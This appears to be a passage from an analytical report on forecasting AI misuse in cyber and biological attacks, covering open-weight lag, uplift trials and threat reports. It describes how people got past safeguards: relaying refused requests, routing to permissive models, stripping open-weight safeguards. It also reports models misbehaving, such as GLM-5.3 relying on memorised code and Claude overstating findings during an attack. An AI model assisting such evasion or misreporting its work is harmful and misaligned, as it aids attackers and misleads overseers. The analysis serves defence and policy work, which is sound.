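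The choice of scoring matters less to the victim of an attack than to a forecaster. A network's owner loses control of it when the attack succeeds, whether the ability behind it developed gradually or suddenly. The owner can also suffer losses before the last step, for example if the intruder steals files but fails to take over the network, but each of those losses also either happens or doesn't. Partial scores can give some warning to a forecaster who would otherwise have none, but they still leave a wide range of possible outcomes. In the example at the start of this section, an estimate of 90%, give or take 4 points, is compatible with a present success rate from 1% to 14% for the whole attack, and the forecaster also has to predict how quickly p will rise.

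### When the hardest step is physical

In many kinds of misuse, a model cannot perform the step that blocks most people. CSIS describes the route to harm as a ladder leading up to a gate. The rungs are the skills and resources an actor needs, and the gate is the point at which that actor can achieve a particular harmful outcome. Everyone starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add others. It can explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material.

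Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a biological weapon required ten steps that AI can help with, each with a 90% chance of success, and one laboratory step that a novice manages 1% of the time. The novice's chance of completing all eleven is 0.9¹⁰ × 0.01 ≈ 0.35%. If better elicitation made the ten AI-assisted steps certain to succeed, that chance would rise only to 1%. For a trained team that manages the laboratory step 80% of the time, the same improvement would raise the chance from 28% to 80%.

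CSIS gives an example of how much work remains outside the model. In a study published in August 2026, researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The researchers were experts with specially trained models, access to DNA synthesis and a laboratory for screening the results. A better model might propose designs that work more often and so reduce the number of tests, but someone would still have to make and test the viruses. CSIS also reports that in a trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage laboratory task.

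The step that stops an attack isn't always physical. A propagandist with unlimited text still needs an audience, and the French agency mostly failed to find one for its 70 fake news sites. Physical barriers also hold back some actors more than others. CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI may help states that have nuclear scientists and civilian nuclear facilities fill gaps in their technical knowledge, even though it does little for an ordinary person.

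A forecast for such a task should therefore track changes in the blocking step as well as in the models. Cheaper equipment, a supplier that does not check its customers, or a recruit with laboratory experience could make an attack feasible without any improvement in AI. CSIS recommends that governments protect the barriers that still work, including by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The US government was due to update its screening framework in August 2025 but had still not finished when CSIS wrote a year later.

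## How access and safeguards decide who can use a capability

An offender also needs access to a model that can do the task. A developer can share a new model with a few partners, sell access to the public with safeguards, or publish the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download. This choice determines who can apply elicitation methods to the model and who can later withdraw access to it.

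| Release | Who can apply elicitation methods | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | The developer and the partners it has vetted | The developer, partner by partner |
| General, with safeguards | Any customer, as far as the filters allow | The developer, by banning accounts or retiring the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power, including by further training | Nobody |

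Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic staff, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the company's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Such restrictions can fail, though, as the incident with the contractors' API key showed.

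When a company retires a hosted model, its users have to move to another. One researcher in the September threat report, who was planning to alter bird flu viruses, used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, and then moved to Haiku 4.5. If Sonnet 4 had been an open-weight model, he could have kept using it.

The Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, skipped the middle stage with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu first gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights after two weeks of this testing, while OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

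A statement about who has access can go out of date within weeks. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled access to the strongest hacking capabilities because open-weight models did not have them yet. By the end of September, Anthropic had tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well models build attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference that chance could easily explain.

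### Why a published model can only become more capable

Let M(t) be the set of elicitation methods that people know at time t. The best performance anyone could get from a published model at that time is

C*(t) = the highest C(model, m) for any method m in M(t).

The model stays fixed, but M(t) grows as people invent methods, and they can always go back to an old one. C*(t) can therefore rise but not fall. Evaluators try only some of the methods known at release, so

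score at release ≤ C*(release) ≤ C*(any later date).

A sound test at release measures the lowest capability a published model will ever offer. This isn't true of a hosted model, because the provider can later block a method or withdraw the model. Users of a published model can also weaken its safeguards. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers did this with GLM-5.3, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

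The inequality holds only if the test measures the right skill. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that Irregular's researchers had planted in open-source code. They found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. The model might do worse on unfamiliar code, in which case its score would not be a minimum. In separate tests of multistage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

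### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

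This criterion is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. It also makes the lag look shorter when scores are noisier, because noise makes two models harder to tell apart. If Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

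Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The second reason matters less for misuse, since outsiders cannot misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag for hacking alone, using two leading Chinese open-weight models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network, it did worse than Claude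 Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

AISI puts open models' lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI limited the short tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which can hide the advantage of stronger models, but the open models still matched the same closed ones when it raised the limit to 50 million and used more tasks. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

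AISI warns that these results don't support inferences about other capabilities. For example, a half-year lag in hacking is not evidence of a similar lag in biology. AISI also does not claim to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights in July. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its average was level with that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older but had never finished the attack.

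Kimi K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench by completing intermediate steps, but it did not reach the final step in any of the 41 tasks. That step is running code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models did in about 20 tasks. An average lag hides this kind of difference. GLM-5.3, released a month later, built complete exploits in Anthropic's tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Lyptus Research had separately estimated a 5.7-month lag for hacking, according to The Decoder.

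On some tests there is no lag. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in a comparison by the security company A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Both matched or beat five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But the test included no Claude models, and every model was given leads and worked inside the company's own four-agent system, which may have reduced a stronger model's advantage.

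All these lags are measured from the release of a closed model, which an offender may never have had access to. If safeguards and restrictions kept him from using Mythos Preview and its public rivals, he first gained the capability with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and the records of his earlier misuse reflect only weaker models.

### Relays and distillation

Offenders can also reach hosted models that developers try to keep from them. Anthropic does not serve some countries, but the virologists' platform described in its September report relayed requests to Claude from dozens of life scientists in those countries, some with military ties. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude.

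Before the ban, the platform's developers had already built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Afterwards they extended it to route biology questions to more permissive models, and they tested each new version to make sure forbidden requests did not go to Claude. Anthropic's filters had therefore worked on Claude but may not have stopped the research.

Other people have used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted footage of a person under surveillance. Banning that user would have had no effect, because the user had no account with Anthropic.

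Distillation can transfer a closed model's abilities to an open one. Anthropic attributes a distillation campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

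These attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and includes no response from them in its account of the campaigns. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Epoch AI's list of models dates the first versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 to before May, too early for the 151 million exchanges to have been used in training them. The claim about those two models must therefore rest on earlier traffic or later updates.

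The number of exchanges also does not measure how much capability Alibaba gained. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation improved dangerous skills in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject, but Claude's safeguards did not carry over. If that is right, distillation both shortens the lag and removes protection. Nobody has measured how long the lag would be without distillation.

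### How well safeguards hold

Developers have tightened safeguards as models have become more capable, so evidence of misuse from older models may overstate how much misuse newer ones will allow. Anthropic can now require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use in an excluded country. Zhipu gave up copying Fable's hacking skills because Fable had stronger protection.

Fasano and colleagues tried simple techniques for bypassing the safeguards on GLM-5.3 and Claude. The techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on the safeguarded Claude models. The comparison was made by a competitor of Zhipu, which develops GLM-5.3. The failure of simple techniques also does not show how well Claude would resist a skilled and patient attacker.

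Other testers have also found weak safeguards on open models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests by CAISI and AISI, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. A security consultant says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards. These discussions are evidence of interest, but not of successful attacks.

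In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent several weeks using the weakest class. Anthropic judges that he got mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a stronger model would have given him. This partial protection depends on the weakest class staying weak. If next year's small models match this year's large ones, Anthropic will have to extend the stricter filters to them.

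Filters also miss work whose purpose is unclear. A customer of one reseller used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters did not intervene, because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker. Two toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered, because the same designs could lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, which would return those capabilities to restricted release.

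Better safeguards on hosted models have a further limit:

reachable capability = the higher of (best open-weight model, best hosted model whose safeguards the offender can get past)

Tighter safeguards lower only the second term. Even if every closed model had perfect safeguards, offenders could still use open-weight models, which trail the frontier by about half a year in hacking. What offenders could do would therefore keep increasing as the frontier advances, but with a delay. The virologists' platform, Zhipu and the bird flu researcher all turned to another model when safeguards got in their way. People who gave up would be less likely to appear in a threat report, so these cases do not show how often refusals end an attempt.

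### What defenders can do with the delay

A delay is useful if defenders have the capability first. AISI describes the lag as time for them to prepare, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and adopt AI-enhanced defences. Defenders seem to be using the time. Besides the flaws that Anthropic's partners found, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in publicly disclosed software flaws after the announcement of Mythos, which suggests that people are using AI to find them on a large scale.

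Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. A published fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. If AI helps defenders publish more fixes, attackers will have more chances to do this unless software makers also deliver the fixes faster.

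Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, the director of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. A case in Anthropic's September report supports his point about attackers' speed. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it.

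How much a delay helps depends on how quickly fixes spread. Suppose that a fix is available when the delay begins and that half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive it every h months. After a delay of L months, the share still exposed is

2^(−L/h).

If the share of machines still exposed halves every month, as it might for software that updates itself, 6% are exposed after four months and less than 1% after seven. If it halves every six months, as it might for hospital equipment, 63% are exposed after four months and 45% after seven. These rates are invented, but they show why the same lag can be long enough to patch one kind of target and far too short for another. Defenders also have to start patching again whenever a stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed.

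### When past misuse overstates or understates what comes next

Suppose a criminal used a hosted model last year to break into computers through a browser flaw. Since then, the provider has tightened its filters and nearly everyone has installed the fix. No open-weight model can do the same work. If we judged by his past success, we would overestimate what he could do with next year's hosted model, even if that model is much more capable.

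The conclusion changes if an open-weight model can do the work. The attacker no longer needs to get past the provider's filters, and he can keep improving his methods because nobody can withdraw the model. The fix for the old flaw still protects people against the old attack, but he can look for new flaws. Last year's record may overstate or understate the danger, depending on whether he or the defenders find those flaws first. If his targets also update slowly, the record probably understates what he will be able to do. Meanwhile, a provider might see less misuse on its platform because he has left it.

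For misuse that depends mainly on persuading or deceiving people, there may be no flaw to fix, so protection depends more on whether people learn to recognise the deception. In biology, the physical steps may hold back an offender whichever model he uses. If those steps do not, a delay helps only if institutions act during it. The US update of the rules for screening DNA orders is already overdue by more than any lag measured for hacking, and nobody knows whether the lag in biology is longer.

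## What controlled studies of uplift found and how long their findings hold

An uplift trial compares how well people with AI and people with only ordinary resources perform the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Researchers assign participants at random, because those who chose AI for themselves might also be more capable or determined.

The researchers also commit in advance to one main outcome. If they instead compared the groups on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect when AI made no difference, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect.

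### A trial in a physical laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the laboratory trial that CSIS cited, the largest public one of its kind. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

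The participants received no instruction beyond the goal of each task. They had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The result applies to the conditions of the trial, and most of these could be different for a later offender.

| Condition | In the trial | For a later offender |
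|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Newer models, or the same ones with better tools |
| Safeguards | Safety filters switched off | Filters switched on, unless he avoids them or uses an open-weight model |
| Training | Four hours on how to use AI | Perhaps months of practice |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | No fixed limit |
| Human help | None, and no study outside the sessions | Possibly partners or advisers |
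| Laboratory | Fully equipped, with materials supplied | He has to find his own |

Companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026). Participants could use GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five days. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and its results appeared six months after the last session.

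The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A difference is not statistically significant if chance alone could easily have produced it. The true effect may still be large, especially when a trial has only nine successes. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead.

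Hong and colleagues estimate that the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval for the rate with AI runs from about 1.6% to 17%. The data are therefore compatible with AI making no difference, distracting people from better sources, or more than doubling their chance of success.

The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, while experts and forecasters surveyed for the study had predicted 12% and 27%. Fewer participants succeeded than either forecast, and Hong and colleagues calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

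AI may have helped on other measures. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

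Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the same upper limit as in the main result), and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, and it describes success on one task, not the production of a virus from start to finish. It is decent evidence against a very large average effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence about whether the effect was modest or absent.

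METR's author reports that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The lower estimates seem reasonable for novices using those models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case or of what people could do with models that have additional tools.

### Written plans and computer tasks

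Earlier trials had tested written work. A RAND trial conducted in 2023 and published in January 2024 found no statistically significant difference between biological attack plans written with AI and those written with only the internet. Hong and colleagues group a 2024 OpenAI study with RAND's as a test of planning and finding information rather than laboratory skill.

RAND's finding did not hold for long. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials with a similar design, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude without safeguards. Biodefence specialists graded the plans. People who used Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer errors that would have ruined the plan.

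Anthropic tested its own models and used different participants and graders from RAND, so the two results do not measure exactly how much models had improved. They still show that a 2023 finding of no uplift was a bad guide to how much models would help with written planning in 2025.

The effect was even larger on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

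The models often did better alone than when novices used them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. Part of that difference may be because the models tested alone were newer, but a medical study found the same pattern. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models given descriptions of patients identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use them.

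A user who leaves out an important detail, or cannot recognise a wrong answer, gets less from a model than a professional tester does. The results of an uplift trial reflect that loss, which may shrink as people gain experience or as models begin to prompt users for missing details.

### Advice about fraud and labour for fraud

The AI Security Institute's study of fraud and cybercrime also reported little uplift, but it had no human participants. Mai and colleagues asked 14 models about romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. They had another model grade the answers on a six-point scale, after checking its grading against that of human experts.

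For usability, 88.5% of the answers received one of the two lowest grades, which covered refusals and generic information. Only 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately, or something more advanced. That share was 22.5%, about four times as high, for models whose safeguards had been removed through further training. The models' limited help overall was therefore partly due to refusals, and does not show that they lacked the knowledge.

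Mai and colleagues also compared the answers with experts' judgement of what an ordinary search would provide, rather than with what a group of people found by searching the web. They made only basic attempts to get past safeguards and did not adapt their questions to the answers, whereas a determined criminal would. The result is best understood as a measure of how much useful advice text models gave someone who made little effort.

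The studio behind a dating-app fraud described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report already knew how to run the scheme and used Claude to replace the staff it would otherwise have needed for the conversations. Claude ran more than 4,700 invented personas and produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. At least 25,000 people talked to the personas, an average of at most about 94 messages per person.

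Even if Mai and colleagues are right that models gave criminals little new information, the dating-app operation could still have been possible only with AI. Measuring this kind of uplift would require a different outcome, such as the number of conversations one worker can handle with a model and without one. That number depends on price and speed as well as knowledge, so it could rise even if a model's criminal advice got no better.

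### What Anthropic can no longer say about skilled users

Hong and colleagues studied novices, so their result is weak evidence about people who already work in laboratories. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It said the evidence about its current models is no longer certain and that it cannot give the same assurance about them.

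Anthropic had already said when it released Opus 4 in 2025 that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help someone with a basic scientific education develop a biological, chemical or similar weapon. In both cases, the company strengthened its safeguards as a precaution. Neither statement is a finding that the models provide such help, and the laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, later found no significant uplift for novices.

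The five biological cases in the same report involve skilled users of this kind. The table lists the help they received and the legitimate purpose each user's work could have had.

| User | Help from Claude | Possible legitimate purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists on a covert platform | Filters blocked a grant application, but Claude later edited other documents from the research | Vaccines and treatments |
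| A bird flu researcher | Planning, data analysis and editing, all from the weakest models | Early warning of dangerous natural strains |
| A reseller's customer | A complete grant application on poxviruses | Understanding how to weaken a virus |
| A venom researcher | A catalogue of toxins and software for improving them | Painkillers and antidepressants |
| A researcher in a national programme | Help with redesigning toxins and writing progress reports | New medicines |

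These conversations may not reveal whether anyone intended harm. Anthropic notes that offenders who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because a careful one would describe the work as medical research. The scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The researcher in the national programme told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague, which could have been ordinary confidentiality or an attempt to hide something dangerous.

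These cases, like Anthropic's others, have no comparison group. A virologist who gets a grant application from Claude in an hour has saved time, but he might have written an equally good one without it in a month. Anthropic considers the cases evidence that scientists linked to certain states want its models enough to evade its controls, often knowing that their work could also serve harmful ends. It concludes that they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

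The physical barriers that hold back novices may hardly matter for these users. Several of them had, or probably had, access to a suitable laboratory, and some of the work required only a computer. Trials could keep finding no uplift for novices while models became increasingly useful to people like them.

### Whether the laboratory result will expire

The contrast between results on written tests and in the laboratory has led to two interpretations. One is that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough, in which case the laboratory result will stop holding for better models, just as RAND's did. The other is that laboratory work involves practical barriers that written tests do not measure and that better advice will not remove. Biologists call much of the practical skill needed tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words.

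Several of Hong and colleagues' findings support the second interpretation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to handle a sample. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think the models had helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

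However, the participants did not do worst at growing cells, the task that seemed to depend most on tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to do it without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. Anthropic had found no uplift in a 2024 pilot with eight people and fairly basic laboratory tasks, but there too everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

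Many more participants failed at DNA assembly, part of which is done at a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out why. In the original analysis, 56 participants had requested the right materials but only 12 had gone on to assemble the DNA correctly, which suggested that most had failed during the hands-on lab work.

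But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 participants who requested any materials had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Only the other 29 had made choices that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

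If all 60 people had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA, twice as many as actually did. This rough estimate of what better advice might have achieved is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Of the 29 people who did make workable choices, 17 still failed, so wrong advice was not the only obstacle.

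The reanalysis makes it hard to defend applying the 2025 result to current models, because they no longer make some of the errors behind it. It does not show that novices using current models would succeed, because correct answers from a model are still only a written test, and the 2025 trial found a wide gap between results on such tests and in the laboratory. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as something future studies could find. No laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published.

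How people use AI may also be part of the barrier, and that could change even if the models did not. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although photographs might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Four hours of training may have been too little. A METR author adds that outside developers can take months to build useful tools around a new model, so a trial that starts soon after the model's release may miss them.

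### A trial that could decide

Repeating the 2025 trial with only the newest models would not fully settle the matter. If the success rate rose, the cause could be better models, users with more experience of AI, or a different set of recruits. A more informative trial would keep the same tasks and randomly assign people to four groups:

- the internet alone;
- models from mid-2025;
- current models;
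- written advice from human experts, who could also look at photographs.

Half of each AI group would get the original four hours of training, and the other half would get several weeks.

If people with current models clearly outperformed people with the old ones, the 2025 result would no longer hold because models had improved. If longer training helped people who used the same old model, users' inexperience would explain part of the original failure. The group with human experts would show how much good advice can achieve. If that group also failed in the lab, better models would not help much as long as they only gave advice, and the finding could hold for years. If it usually succeeded, bad advice was the main barrier in 2025, and improvements in AI could remove it quickly.

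To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 12%, such a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as in 2025. Researchers could use fewer people if the main outcome were progress through the individual steps. They would also need access to models that companies may have retired, or an open-weight model from 2025 as a substitute.

The original trial cost $1.9 million, but METR's author thinks a shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. He proposes a trial about every six months, or a continuous one that recruits new participants as new models appear. Either would show how quickly results go out of date. He thinks a delay of a few months is tolerable if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do with an open-weight model. Studies of skilled users will be harder,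 because experts are difficult to recruit and original research has no agreed measure of success.

Future trials may also have to test more than a chatbot. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) considers AI agents that operate specialised biological software, such as programs for designing or analysing genetic material. This software normally requires expertise in both biology and computing. An agent could choose the right program, prepare the data and interpret the results for someone who has neither. It could also help experts design things they otherwise couldn't. The brief recommends testing agents and tools together, because the combination may have abilities that neither has alone.

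The brief is a preliminary assessment based on consultations with experts, and it does not measure uplift. But it identifies a change that could make even a well-run trial of chatbots obsolete. The brief predicts that agents will become able to coordinate experiments through automated laboratories that accept outside work. A novice who can send his experiments to such a laboratory no longer needs hands-on laboratory skill. His success would then depend more on the quality of the agent's plan and on whether the laboratory and its suppliers check what they are asked to make.

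## Whether earlier evidence of cyber misuse predicted what followed

Cyber misuse offers the best available test of whether present evidence predicts future misuse. Google and Anthropic have reported on cyber misuse repeatedly since January 2025, and AISI measured models' hacking skills over much of the same period. We can therefore compare what a careful reader of each report would have expected with what happened next.

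### From research assistant to operator

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) described how attackers were using Google's Gemini model. State-backed groups from more than 20 countries had tried it. According to TechTarget, they used Gemini to research targets, explain concepts and write or correct simple code. Openly malicious requests triggered its safeguards. People still planned and carried out the attacks themselves. Google found no new capabilities and, Tech Monitor reported, concluded that AI let attackers work faster and at higher volume but did not bring disruptive change.

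By November 2025, Google had changed its assessment. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) wrote that attackers were no longer using AI only to work more productively, and were now deploying malware that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. Google called this a new operational phase.

In the same month, Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002, its name for a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, including scanning networks, writing attack code, testing stolen passwords and sorting data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic presented the case as the first large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, but it reported that Claude's output had overstated its findings and sometimes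 listed passwords that did not work.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could have used to check it, and critics questioned whether the model had done much that existing hacking tools could not. The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. If AI performs 90 routine steps and a person makes ten decisions, AI has done 90% of the steps, even if the attack would have failed without those decisions.

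Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), however, reported that attackers were only beginning to show interest in agents, which are models that plan and carry out many steps by themselves, and that Google had no evidence that they had used agents in real attacks. Google had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed groups, and the new AI-enabled malware was still experimental. One program, HONESTCUE, used Gemini to generate code and ran it in the memory of the victim's computer. Google thought that a single person or small group with modest skills was developing it. Google and Anthropic observe different customers using different models, so both accounts could be accurate.

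### An exploit that Google believes AI helped develop

In May 2026, the next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. Criminals had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

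The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. The flaw was in the program's logic, where the developer had written an exception that contradicted the security rule. Google considers language models better suited to finding this kind of contradiction than conventional scanners, which look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of data.

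Google inferred AI's involvement from the script because it did not have the attackers' conversations with a model. The script contained textbook-style explanations, detailed help menus and an invented severity score. Google believes that the model was not Gemini but does not know which one the attackers used. It has "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The evidence that AI helped to exploit the flaw is stronger, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script.

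Google had warned of something like this a month earlier. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expected that AI would eventually make software harder to attack than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk".

### Autumn 2026

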